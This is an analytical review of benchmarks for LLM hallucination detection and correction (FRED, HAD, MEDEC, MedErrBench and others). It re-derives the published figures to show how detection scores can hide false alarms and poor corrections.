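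Phi-4's lead in detection was small. The figures are consistent with a test of 148 passages, 100 of which contained errors. o3 flagged all 100 and Phi-4 flagged 99, but o3 also flagged about 23 of the 48 clean passages, while Phi-4 flagged only 16. Phi-4's lead therefore comes entirely from seven fewer false alarms, which its training on clean passages could explain. By the same estimate, o3 led in editing by 11 to 21 passages.

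The gap between detection and editing is wider for Qwen3-14B. It scored a slightly higher binary detection F1 than o3 on the financial data, but its edited passages were accurate 12 to 18 percentage points less often, so someone choosing between the two by binary F1 would have picked the worse editor.

In the most extreme case, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 40.1% of the financial passages both before and after GPT-4.1 mini edited them. Tan and colleagues attribute this to weak numerical reasoning, and the same model did improve the FAVA passages by about 30 points. But the rate could have stayed the same either because the model left most of the errors in place or because it fixed some passages and added errors to an equal number of clean ones. Counting the repaired and damaged passages would show which happened.

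### What FRED's overall score seems to include

Tan and colleagues report an "overall" score alongside the six type scores and the binary score, but give no formula for it. It appears to include the binary decisions, which would make it a poor summary of performance by type.

Recall is a simple fraction, so the published percentages give clues to the number of errors behind them. On the FAVA data, the figures for all four models fit 60 passages with an entity error, 50 with a relation error, 58 with a contradictory statement, 48 with an invented one, 52 with a subjective one and 56 with an unverifiable one. That makes 324 type decisions, plus 100 binary decisions on the faulty passages. Pooling all 424 gives exactly the published overall recall:

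| Model | Recall over the 324 type decisions | Binary recall | Recall over all 424 | Published overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.3 | 100 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| o3 | 65.4 | 100 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 51.5 | 97.0 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Phi-4 | 79.9 | 99.0 | 84.4 | 84.4 |

The same counts also reproduce the published overall precision of all four models. This is an inference from the tables, but eight matches to the decimal place are unlikely to be chance.

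Without the binary decisions, overall F1 would fall from 54.6 to 45.2 for GPT-4.1 mini, from 69.8 to 63.2 for o3, from 57.8 to 48.1 for Phi-4-mini, and from 79.8 to 76.0 for Phi-4. The ranking would stay the same, but the binary decisions raise the weaker models' published scores most. Without them, Phi-4's lead over o3 would grow from 10 points to nearly 13.

The financial figures support the same conclusion, though they don't fit a single set of counts as neatly. GPT-4.1 mini's overall recall on the financial data is 58.4, with 63.3 for numerical errors, 53.3 for relation errors and below 29 for every other type. For 58.4 to be a weighted average of these recalls, at least 86% of the errors would have to be numerical or relation errors, compared with 28% in the training data.

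### HAD: one answer with type, place and correction

HAD, published in October 2025, covers more kinds of text, including stories, summaries, dialogue and mathematics. Its detectors give the error type, the faulty words and a corrected version in a single answer. For example, a chatbot asked for three types of pre-trained language model might list BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF, but TF-IDF is a formula for weighting words. The detector labels this a factual recall error, marks "TF-IDF" and replaces it with RoBERTa.

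Xu and colleagues trained their detectors on about 90,000 examples and tested them on 1,124 outputs with an inserted error and 1,124 without one. The scores for spans and corrections measure word overlap with the reference answer.

| System | Binary accuracy | Accuracy including type | Span F1 | Correction F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA | 59.43 | – | 36.56 | 66.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.50 | 39.72 | 48.15 | 45.37 |
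| GPT-4o | 63.08 | 40.30 | 57.79 | 62.90 |
| HAD-14B | 89.10 | 83.05 | 76.01 | 77.97 |
| HAD-14B-Binary | 87.77 | – | 78.73 | 81.88 |

A system that flags a faulty output but mislabels the error gets credit in the first accuracy column but not the second. The gap between the columns therefore separates wrong labels from missed errors, which FRED's tables can do only indirectly. GPT-4o flagged but mislabeled 46% of the faulty outputs, and HAD-14B 12%.

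GPT-4o also raised many false alarms, although Xu and colleagues asked neutrally whether the text contained any hallucination and showed it one clean and one faulty example. Its accuracy was 40.30%, and half of the test outputs were clean, so it got at most 81% of the clean ones right. Its average recall over the twelve possible labels was higher, at 46.61%. Because clean outputs are only one of those labels, GPT-4o must have done worse on them than on a typical error type, and it probably got fewer than half of them right. A prompt that assumes an error therefore can't be the only cause of over-flagging.

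FAVA was the worst at marking the faulty words but scored higher on correction than GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. This is probably because the correction score measures word overlap, which favors an editor that changes little. Xu and colleagues also scored spans and corrections only on faulty outputs, so damaging clean text would not lower an editor's score.

HAD-14B-Binary was trained on the same data as HAD-14B but didn't have to name the type of error. It was slightly worse at binary detection but better at locating and correcting errors. Having to name the type may therefore make a model worse at correcting errors, at least at this size.

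A separate table gives HAD-14B's results by type:

| Error type | Test items | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent structure, such as repetition | 197 | 85.79 | 89.66 |
| Information with no basis in the input | 127 | 83.46 | 84.80 |
| Fabricated entity | 74 | 74.32 | 81.48 |
| Contradiction within the output | 152 | 71.05 | 74.48 |
| Contradiction with the input | 150 | 63.33 | 71.43 |
| Omitted information | 95 | 67.37 | 70.72 |
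| Made-up claim about a real entity | 67 | 55.22 | 70.48 |
| Wrong type of task | 40 | 87.50 | 63.06 |
| Unmet requirement, such as length | 102 | 44.12 | 47.12 |
| Factual recall error | 66 | 31.82 | 35.90 |
| Factual inference error (several facts confused) | 54 | 16.67 | 26.87 |

The two types on which HAD-14B scored lowest are ordinary factual mistakes. It often labelled outputs containing them as free of hallucination, which Xu and colleagues attribute to a lack of background knowledge. Adding a relevant passage from Wikipedia raised F1 to 52.17 on inference errors and to 97.99 on fabricated entities. F1 on recall errors barely rose, to 37.84.

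This table doesn't match the headline results. Its average F1, including the score for clean outputs, is 66.88, while the headline figure is 76.29. Its recall figures also imply an accuracy including type of about 76%, not 83.05%. The two sets of numbers probably come from different versions of the model or the test, so the type scores are a better guide to which errors are hard than to how well the final model does.

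### How inserted errors differ from real ones

Phi-4 had an F1 score of 93.6 on invented statements in the synthetic FAVA data. On invented statements in real answers, the FAVA model's F1 was 16.7 for ChatGPT's text and 52.2 for Llama2-Chat 70B's. The comparison is loose because Phi-4 is newer and larger than the model behind FAVA, and the two tests count errors differently. But even GPT-4.1 mini, which had no special training, scored 50.0 on the inserted statements.

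Some of the difference comes from how the tests are built. In one of Mishra and colleagues' training examples, a model added a made-up sentence about the arcade game *Solvalou* winning the "Shooting Star Award" in 2020. The detector's evidence includes the article that the rest of the passage paraphrases, so only the made-up sentence has no counterpart there. With a real answer, an award might be missing from the retrieved documents only because the search was poor.

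Inserted errors also differ from real ones in their mix of types, and not only in the share that are invented things. Relation errors were 19.9% of the errors inserted for FAVA, but less than 5% of those in real answers from ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat 70B. People who insert errors can match the natural proportions if someone has measured them, but the test would then again have few examples of the rare types.

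The best evidence that models detect inserted errors better than real ones comes from tests of the same model on both. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) does this with long image descriptions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a word-level F1 of 0.64 on inserted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. Some of the gap could be due to a lower share of wrong words in the real descriptions, which would reduce F1 by itself. But the drop is very large, and GPT-5.4 also did much worse on real newspaper errors than on inserted ones. Inserted errors are small changes to otherwise clean text, while a model that misreads an image may write several consistent sentences based on the mistake.

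The models ranked in nearly the same order on both halves of *DetailVerifyBench*. Tests with inserted errors may therefore be a reasonable way to choose between general-purpose models, even though the scores greatly overstate how many real errors a model will find. It isn't safe to assume the same for FRED and HAD, where some of the models were trained on errors from the same process that produced the test. Tan and colleagues acknowledge evaluating their models only on synthetic data.

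HAD's detectors were also tested on outside benchmarks. On FaithBench, a collection of summaries by modern language models, HAD-14B had a balanced accuracy of 51.85%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best of the twelve systems tested, HAD-14B-Binary, reached only 57.74%. Another benchmark, HaluEval, includes real chatbot responses to general instructions. On that part, HAD-14B scored 79.94%, slightly below GPT-4o's 81.30%, although it had beaten GPT-4o by 26 points on HAD's own test.

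FAVA's binary accuracy on HAD's test was 59.43%, where guessing gives 50%. This suggests that training may not carry over even from one set of inserted errors to another. But FAVA was at a disadvantage, because Xu and colleagues gave it no reference documents for most tasks, and HAD's list includes faults it wasn't trained to detect, such as ignoring a length limit.

The most encouraging result for inserted errors comes from *HalluPeer* (2026), a study of detecting false statements in scientific peer reviews. A detector trained only on inserted errors found all 20 real errors that annotators had identified in 1,161 reviews, though with so few errors its true recall could be as low as 83%. It also flagged about 250 of the clean reviews (22.1%), so only about one flag in 14 was correct. That might suit an editor who wants a shortlist to read, but not a system that changes text automatically.

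*HalluPeer* also tested whether the detector had merely learned patterns specific to the model that inserted its training errors. When two other models inserted the test errors, binary F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. The definitions and the procedure stayed the same, however, so this result is stronger evidence about the effect of changing the inserting model than about the difference between inserted and real errors.

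Researchers can also provoke models into making errors instead of writing the errors themselves. Belikova and Rykov call such data semi-natural and give the example of PsiloQA, whose creators asked models questions but withheld the text needed to answer them. This method produces plenty of errors that are the model's own, but someone still has to find and label each one. Models may also make different mistakes when they lack the source than when they misread it.

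## Clinical notes, where finding and correcting are scored apart

Tests on clinical notes give separate scores for finding an error and correcting it. In the best-known test, the model that found errors most accurately had the lowest correction score.

Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025) introduced *MEDEC*, a benchmark of 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one error. Most come from public medical exam questions, with the right answer or a wrong one written into the patient's story. The other 488 are notes from three US hospital systems. Medical students put errors into half of them by replacing a term with a similar but wrong one.

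A system must say whether the note contains an error, give the number of the faulty sentence, and rewrite that sentence. The correction score is the average of ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT, which all compare the rewritten sentence with a single reference. The test set has 925 notes, of which 475 contain an error. Two doctors marked 569 of the 925 notes for comparison.

| | Flag accuracy | Sentence accuracy | Correction score |
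|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 65.6% | 0.28 |
| o1-mini | 69.1% | 59.7% | 0.62 |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 61.4% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 65.7% | 55.7% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.1% | 35.4% | 0.39 |
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 65.9% | 0.45 |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 66.8% | 0.71 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the models on both detection scores but came last on correction. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best correction score of any model but ranked fourth at flagging notes. The doctors show the same pattern. Doctor 1 flagged notes more accurately than anyone else but had a much lower correction score than Doctor 2.

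### Why o1-preview caught more errors but scored lower

Claude's lead on flags doesn't mean it found more errors. The next table gives recall by error type, first as the share of faulty notes the system flagged, then as the share in which it also chose the right sentence.

| Error type (test notes) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (174) | 59.8% / 53.4% | 96.6% / 83.9% | 83.3% / 68.6% | 72.3% / 67.9% |
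| Management (168) | 61.3% / 48.8% | 93.5% / 76.8% | 82.7% / 60.0% | 68.9% / 63.1% |
| Treatment (58) | 60.3% / 53.4% | 93.1% / 89.7% | 72.0% / 68.0% | 72.7% / 69.7% |
| Pharmacotherapy (57) | 70.2% / 63.2% | 96.5% / 89.5% | 80.0% / 72.0% | 81.8% / 75.8% |
| Causal organism (18) | 83.3% / 72.2% | 100% / 100% | 72.7% / 72.7% | 42.9% / 28.6% |

"Management" means the next step in a patient's care, "pharmacotherapy" means the choice of drug, and "causal organism" means the germ that causes an infection. The doctors' percentages are based on fewer cases because they cover only the notes the doctors marked. For example, Doctor 2's 42.9% for causal organisms could be three notes out of seven or six out of fourteen.

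o1-preview had higher recall than Claude on every type. Its accuracy was lower because it also flagged far more of the clean notes, which have no error type and so don't appear in the table. The recall figures and the overall accuracy together give the number of clean notes that each model handled correctly:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty notes flagged (of 475) | 297 | 452 |
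| Faulty notes with the right sentence found | 255 | 396 |
| Clean notes passed (of 450) | 352 | 172 |
| Flag accuracy | 70.2% | 67.5% |
| F1 on flags | 0.68 | 0.75 |

o1-preview wrongly flagged 62% of the clean notes and Claude 22%. Sentence accuracy also gives credit for passing a clean note, which is why Claude led on it despite finding the right sentence in 141 fewer notes.

If the benchmark had used F1 instead of accuracy, o1-preview would have ranked above Claude at detection as well as correction. Claude's F1 of 0.68 is almost exactly what a system would get by flagging every note.

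Which model is more useful depends on how common errors are. About half the notes in MEDEC contain an error. If only one note in 20 did, and each model caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates as on MEDEC, about one in 13 of o1-preview's flags would be correct, compared with one in eight of Claude's. o1-preview would still miss far fewer errors.

### What Claude's correction score measures

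Ben Abacha and colleagues attribute part of the gap in correction scores to Claude's tendency to add an explanation to its correction. The metrics count every extra word as a departure from the reference.

In one of their examples, a boy with repeated infections has no measurable antibodies, and the note gives the wrong immune disorder. The reference correction is "Bruton agammaglobulinemia". Claude and four OpenAI models all answered "X-linked agammaglobulinemia", another name for the same disease, but Claude also justified its answer. The corrected sentence alone has a ROUGE-1 score of about 0.94. Adding 60 words of explanation that match no more of the reference's words would lower the score to 0.34.

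The three metrics penalise Claude very unevenly. Its BERTScore of 0.10 was the lowest of any model, but its BLEURT score of 0.51 was higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash's and slightly higher than Doctor 1's. Claude chose the right sentence in 86% of the faulty notes it flagged, about the same as o1-preview's 88%, so wrong sentences aren't the main cause of its low BERTScore. A simple test of whether its explanations lower the score would be to cut them from Claude's answers and score the answers again.

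But some of Claude's corrections were wrong. One note describes a young man who collapsed while pitching in a baseball game. The note gives the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, but the correct diagnosis is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickened heart muscle. Claude accepted the diagnosis and changed a different sentence, which said there were no audible murmurs. The note now reports a murmur typical of aortic stenosis, an invented finding that supports the wrong diagnosis. Claude still gets full credit for flagging this note.

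Returning the faulty sentence unchanged, with the wrong diagnosis still in it, would give a ROUGE-1 score of 0.92, because 22 of its 24 words match the reference. That is higher than o1-preview's average of 0.69.

Doctor 1's low correction score also has more than one cause. Ben Abacha and colleagues note that Doctor 1 wrote longer corrections than Doctor 2 and that the two sometimes disagreed about the medicine. On the hospital notes, Doctor 1's accuracy was 76.0% for flagging errors but only 41.8% for identifying the sentence. So in about a third of those notes, Doctor 1 correctly reported an error but chose a different sentence from the answer key. A rewrite of a different sentence is unlikely to resemble the reference. On the exam texts, this happened in fewer than 5% of notes, but the correction score was only 0.49, so wording and medical disagreement must account for much of the gap.

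The next table splits the correction scores by error type:

| Error type | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Management | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Treatment | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Pharmacotherapy | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Causal organism | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

o1-preview flagged at least 93% of every type, but its corrections of management errors scored much lower than the rest. Part of the reason may be that a patient's next step often has several defensible answers. One management note describes a woman with anaemia and stomach pain who has a test for blood in her stool. The answer key counts this as an error because she should have been referred for an endoscopy. Doctor 2 and Claude both passed the note as correct, while Doctor 1 recommended a follow-up to an earlier cervical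 biopsy. An exam asks for the best next step, so a wrong option can still be a reasonable thing to do.

### Scores for attempted corrections only

MEDEC's correction score covers only the notes where both the system and the answer key offer a correction. It therefore doesn't penalize a system for missing an error or rewriting a correct sentence. This rule helped Claude more than o1-preview, which attempted more corrections. If every missed error had counted as zero, Claude's score would have fallen from 0.28 to 0.17 and o1-preview's from 0.70 to 0.66.

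The rule had a much larger effect in the competition that first used the dataset. *Overview of the MEDIQA-CORR 2024 Shared Task* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) ranks 15 teams by the same correction score. It also reports a composite score, which gives 1 point when the system and the answer key both mark a note as error-free, 0 when only one does, and the correction score when both mark an error.

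A team's composite score is lower than its flag accuracy only because its corrections are imperfect, so the difference shows how many errors it flagged:

errors flagged = 925 × (flag accuracy − composite) / (1 − correction score)

The third and fifth columns below come from this formula.

| System | Flag accuracy | Errors flagged (of 475) | Correction score | Correction score if misses count as zero | Composite |
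|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptMind | 62.2% | 207 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| HSE NLP | 52.2% | 44 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Edinburgh Clinical NLP | 66.9% | 340 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MediFact | 73.7% | 337 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 baseline | 65.6% | 400 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Calling every note correct | 48.6% | 0 | – | 0 | 0.49 |

HSE NLP came third in the official ranking with a correction score based on about 44 notes, or 9% of the errors. One version of its system combined three language models and reported an error only if all three did, which may explain why it flagged so few. MediFact had the second-best flag accuracy but came fourteenth on correction. When misses count as zero, its score is close to that of PromptMind, which officially came second.

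The composite score also has a weakness, because it gives full marks for every clean note a system leaves alone. A system that called all 925 notes correct would score 0.49, higher than the GPT-4 baseline and four of the 15 teams. Whichever score is reported, readers also need to know how many errors the system flagged and how many clean notes it changed.

WangLab, the first-place team, had a flag accuracy of 86.5% and a correction score of 0.79. Ben Abacha and colleagues marked its results and those of another team, Maven, for possible use of test data. Both teams had drawn on the exam questions used to make most of the notes.

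The same exposure could help any model trained on the questions. Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest this as a reason o1-preview's flag accuracy was 72.9% on the exam texts but 57.6% on the private hospital notes. But Claude's was higher on the hospital notes (75.0%) than on the exam texts (67.5%), and o1-preview's correction score was nearly the same on both. o1-preview's flag accuracy may instead have dropped because it raised more false alarms on the hospital notes.

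### Retrieved examples and newer models

Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, tested nine models on MEDEC, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They put ten worked examples from the training set into each prompt. In one condition they chose the examples at random, and in the other they retrieved the ten most similar to the note being checked. These are four of the results with retrieved examples:

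| Model | Flag accuracy | Sentence accuracy | Correction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.1% | 69.8% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.9% | 70.4% | 0.67 |
| o1-mini | 72.3% | 65.6% | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.2% | 67.2% | 0.35 |

Each of the three scores has a different leader, although the top three models score similarly. Claude is still far behind on correction. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to a conservative writing style meant to avoid hallucinations. But a system that changed too little would score well on these metrics, so Claude's long explanations are a more likely cause.

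GPT-5 behaved much like o1-preview. It flagged 95% of the faulty notes, and its accuracy implies that it flagged about 48% of the clean ones. GPT-4.1 flagged 67% of the faulty notes and 21% of the clean ones. The two models' flag accuracies, 74.1% and 72.9%, don't show this difference. GPT-5 flagged diagnosis and management errors about equally often, but its correction score was 0.71 for diagnosis and 0.54 for management.

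Retrieval helped mainly by preventing false alarms. Compared with random examples, it lowered GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate from 24.4% to 21.1%, while the number of errors flagged barely changed (320 and 319). The paper's abstract says that retrieval increased recall in finding the faulty sentence by 5% to 10%, but for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the published figures by type imply gains of only about two points and one point, respectively.

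The paper's breakdown of GPT-4.1's mistakes is also hard to reconcile with the model's scores. It lists 143 near misses, where the model chose a neighbouring sentence, and only six needless corrections. The accuracy figures imply 156 missed errors, 95 false alarms and 23 cases where the model chose the wrong sentence. These add up to 274, the same total as in the breakdown, so the problem is probably with the categories.

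When Ahmed and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 which sentence was wrong, its correction score rose from 0.67 to 0.72. The real benefit was probably larger, because the 0.67 covers only errors the model had flagged itself, while the 0.72 also includes errors it would otherwise have missed.

The answer key is open to dispute. On 242 notes that both doctors marked, they agreed on whether the note contained an error 69.0% of the time and on which sentence contained it 57.9% of the time.

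Ahmed and colleagues could not access some of the most advanced reasoning models of 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MEDEC* page has results for 13 models on 597 notes, which is the number of exam-based notes in the test set. The page records only whether each flag was right, so it can't show which models locate or correct errors well.

### Ten error types in three languages

*MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to English, Chinese and Arabic. It kept MEDEC's five error types and added errors in physiology, anatomy, histology (the study of tissue), epidemiology, and the interpretation of lab values. Language models turned exam questions into clinical notes with a right or wrong answer, and clinicians supplied cases for missing error types. Two clinicians reviewed every note. The test sets contain 208 notes in English, 200 in Chinese and 97 in Arabic.

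Each cell below gives detection accuracy, sentence accuracy and the ROUGE-1 score for correction.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5 | 77.9% / 77.4% / 0.77 | 75.0% / 73.5% / 0.79 | 67.0% / 50.5% / 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.2% / 57.7% / 0.70 | 73.5% / 70.5% / 0.80 | 71.1% / 50.5% / 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.7% / 58.2% / 0.70 | 65.0% / 64.0% / 0.83 | 60.8% / 50.5% / 0.68 |
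| GPT-4o | 59.6% / 34.6% / 0.42 | 63.0% / 20.5% / 0.27 | 68.0% / 32.0% / 0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.4% / 52.4% / 0.49 | 50.5% / 11.5% / 0.24 | 57.7% / 17.5% / 0.26 |
| MedGemma-4B | 50.5% / 43.8% / 0.51 | 52.5% / 50.0% / 0.55 | 45.4% / 43.3% / 0.44 |

Doubao-1.5, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, led on all three scores in English. In Chinese and Arabic, DeepSeek-V3 had the best correction score, although several models detected errors more accurately. In English, GPT-4o detected errors slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 but was far behind it on the other two scores.

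GPT-4o's sentence accuracy is suspiciously low. In English it is 25 points below its detection accuracy, but the gap was nine points on MEDEC, even though both benchmarks draw many of their notes from the same collection of exam questions. The model may have numbered the sentences differently from the answer key. Formatting problems almost certainly affected ALLAM-7B, an Arabic model whose detection accuracy in English was 2.9%. Random yes-or-no answers would have been right about half the time, so the scoring program must have failed to parse most of ALLAM-7B's answers.

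The correction scores in *MedErrBench* aren't comparable with MEDEC's, because a system gets a score of 1 for leaving a clean note unchanged. This probably explains why MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, has a higher correction score than GPT-4o in all three languages. Its detection and sentence accuracy are close to what a system would get by calling every note correct. It is less clear how a note is scored when the system and the reference disagree about whether it contains an error. If all such notes counted as zero, no correction score could exceed detection accuracy, but DeepSeek-V3's does in every language.

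Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect the quality of the corrections. A clinician graded 50 Chinese outputs from each of two models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.52 and GPT-4o-mini 0.17. Their ROUGE-1 scores were 0.57 and 0.24.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether listing the ten error types in the prompt helps. Without worked examples, adding the names and definitions lowered DeepSeek-V3's detection accuracy from 69.0% to 65.0% but raised its correction score from 0.66 to 0.73. Doubao-1.5's accuracy rose from 69.5% to 75.0%, and its correction score rose from 0.64 to 0.67. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that the test used the 200 Chinese notes. If so, DeepSeek-V3's drop amounts to eight notes and could be due to chance.

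### Management or treatment

Ma and colleagues say that no error type was consistently hard for every model. They mention a few individual weaknesses, such as Llama3-8B's on management errors in Arabic, but give no table of scores by type. The test sets would be too small to score most types reliably. In English, four types make up about 96% of the errors, so if the test set has the same mix, the other six types account for only about four of its 104 faulty notes.

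Reviewers also found that 7.5% of the English test notes, or about 16, had the wrong type label. Around 60% of these mistakes were mix-ups between management and treatment.

The definitions make this confusion easy. Management is supposed to cover decisions that involve neither drugs nor surgery, such as whether to keep a patient under observation. Treatment covers surgery, procedures and drugs, but choosing the wrong drug also counts as pharmacotherapy.

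The benchmark's own examples don't follow these rules. Its example of a management error is recommending opening a stabbed man's chest when he needs a chest tube, and both are procedures. Its example of a treatment error is recommending naloxone instead of diazepam, a wrong choice of drug.

Mislabelled types don't affect the scores for detection, location or correction, because none of those tasks involves naming the type. But they distort any breakdown by type, including MEDEC's, which has the same two categories. In one MEDEC example, pinning a newborn's sleeve to his shirt so that his broken collarbone can heal is labelled management, though many people would call it treatment. If MEDEC's labels are mixed up in the same way, the real gap between o1-preview's correction scores for treatment (0.73) and management (0.60) is probably wider than published.

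## Tests that separate finding an error from fixing it

Suppose a system flags sentences that look wrong and then rewrites them. It receives 100 sentences, of which 30 are wrong. The detector flags 24 of the 30, and the editor repairs 18 of those. The detector also flags 10 correct sentences, and the editor introduces errors into 5 of them. Precision is 24/34, recall is 24/30, and detection F1 is 0.75. The finished text still has 17 wrong sentences: 6 that the detector missed, 6 that the editor failed to repair, and 5 that the editor made wrong.

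### Where the remaining errors come from

The number of errors left depends on four rates:

errors left = W − (W × r × c) + (C × f × s)

W and C are the numbers of wrong and correct sentences. The detector has recall r (0.80 here) and false-alarm rate f (10/70). The editor repairs a share c (0.75) of the errors it receives and spoils a share s (0.50) of the correct sentences flagged by mistake. Detection F1 does not depend on c or s.

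| Change to the system | Detection F1 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 17 |
| Detector finds all 30 errors | 0.86 | 12.5 |
| Detector raises no false alarms | 0.89 | 12 |
| Editor spoils nothing | 0.75 | 12 |
| Editor repairs every error it receives | 0.75 | 11 |
| Editor repairs nothing and spoils every false alarm | 0.75 | 40 |

Perfect repair helps more than any other single change, but it doesn't change detection F1. This is how o3 could edit better than Phi-4 while scoring lower on detection, and how ChatGPT could flag most errors and still lower a text's FActScore. In MEDEC, too, the model with the highest detection accuracy came last on correction, partly because of how it worded its answers.

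The same system would make a cleaner text worse. If only 5 of the 100 sentences were wrong, it would fix 3 and introduce errors into about 7 correct ones, leaving about 9 errors. It fixes as many sentences as it spoils when roughly 11 in 100 are wrong.

These rates also determine when a doubtful sentence is worth editing. An edit removes an error 75% of the time if the sentence is wrong and creates one 50% of the time if it is right, so it is worthwhile only if the sentence has more than a 40% chance of being wrong. Someone who only wants suspicious sentences highlighted could accept a much lower threshold.

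### Supplying the location

To measure repair separately, researchers can give the editor the true location of each error and compare its repairs with those it makes unaided. The editor in the example repairs 18 of the 30 errors unaided. With the true locations it would repair 22 or 23, if the errors the detector missed are no harder to fix than the others. The experiment also needs a control, such as giving the editor a random location, because a second attempt can succeed by luck.

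Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind, though it tested mistakes in reasoning rather than false facts. Google's PaLM 2 wrote step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, and the researchers recorded the first wrong step in each. In one solution, the model dropped "hypochlorite" from a list of words it was sorting alphabetically. GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding the mistakes, with 52.9% accuracy. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly, so the task was not ambiguous.

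In the repair test, a program cut each solution off just before the wrong step. PaLM 2 then wrote a different step and finished the solution.

| Task | Wrong answers corrected: true location | Wrong answers corrected: random location | Right answers lost: true location | Right answers lost: random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 24% | 12% | 11% | 16% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 44% | 20% | 7% | 7% |
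| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% | 11% | 13% |
| Arithmetic | 18% | 11% | 0% | 9% |
| Closing brackets | 18% | 5% | 7% | 16% |

Some right answers were at risk because a solution can contain a wrong step and still end correctly.

Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. Giving PaLM 2 the true location of a mistake helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong. The comparison also mixes two models, since GPT-4 had the highest score for finding mistakes and PaLM 2 made the repairs. PaLM 2's accuracy at finding mistakes was at most 24.7%, which is within the range of its repair rates. The repairs did not require PaLM 2 to identify what was wrong, because the program removed the faulty step and looked for a replacement that differed from it.

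Losing correct answers matters more when the original accuracy is high. Tyen and colleagues calculated that on the object-tracking task, their procedure would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. They also simulated imperfect detectors and found that for most tasks, gains exceeded losses once the detector located 60% to 70% of mistakes, but the small detector they trained located at most 38%.

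### Newer tests on reasoning

Later experiments give less support to the idea that models can fix any error they can find. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave five models a maths task with four options per question. When a model chose wrongly, they told it only that its answer was incorrect. Guessing at random among the other three options would succeed 33.3% of the time.

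| Model | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% |

The last two did far worse than guessing, so they must often have repeated their answer or moved to another tempting wrong one. Yet the models could notice some errors, since without any hint they revised wrong answers between about 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. Their accuracy still hardly changed. Tao and colleagues conclude that neither finding nor fixing is always the bottleneck. Their hints helped partly by telling models when an answer was right, which led the models to keep at least 97% of their correct answers.

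In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), showing a model where its error was helped only slightly more than telling it that its solution was wrong. Told only that the solution was wrong, the model corrected 16.9% of its solutions within three attempts. It corrected 20.3% when given the true location of the faulty words and 19.9% when an automatic detector marked them. The paper presents the detector's result as 98% of the upper bound, meaning the result with the true location, but the model reached 83% of that bound with no location. Even with the true location, about four in five solutions stayed wrong.

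Finding errors also remains difficult. According to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models fail to locate mistakes in students' solutions even when given a correct solution. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports more promising results for models checking their own reasoning. In about 63% of cases, the reasoning before the point a model chose was free of errors, judged against error locations supplied by three stronger models. But a model can get credit for choosing a point that is too early, so the figure doesn't measure how often models found the exact mistake.

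*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) still starts from the conclusion of Tyen and colleagues. It supplies the error and tests whether presenting that error differently in the conversation makes a model more likely to flag it. The paper states that it did not measure how often the method would make a model "correct" a true statement. Any experiment that presents only real errors has this gap, because it leaves out true sentences spoiled by editing, which made up 5 of the 17 errors in the example.

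### Location and repair in clinical notes

In the closest equivalent on factual text, Ahmed and colleagues told GPT-4.1 which sentence of a MEDEC note was wrong. Without that help, GPT-4.1's correction score was 0.67, but it falls to 0.45 if the errors it missed are counted as zero. By that count, giving the model the location raised its score by about 0.27 points rather than 0.05, assuming it then attempted every correction.

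Missed errors were therefore GPT-4.1's main problem. GPT-5 flagged 95% of the errors, so the same adjustment lowers its score only from 0.65 to 0.61. Better recall would improve GPT-5's results only slightly, because its larger problems are imperfect corrections and false alarms on about half of the clean notes.

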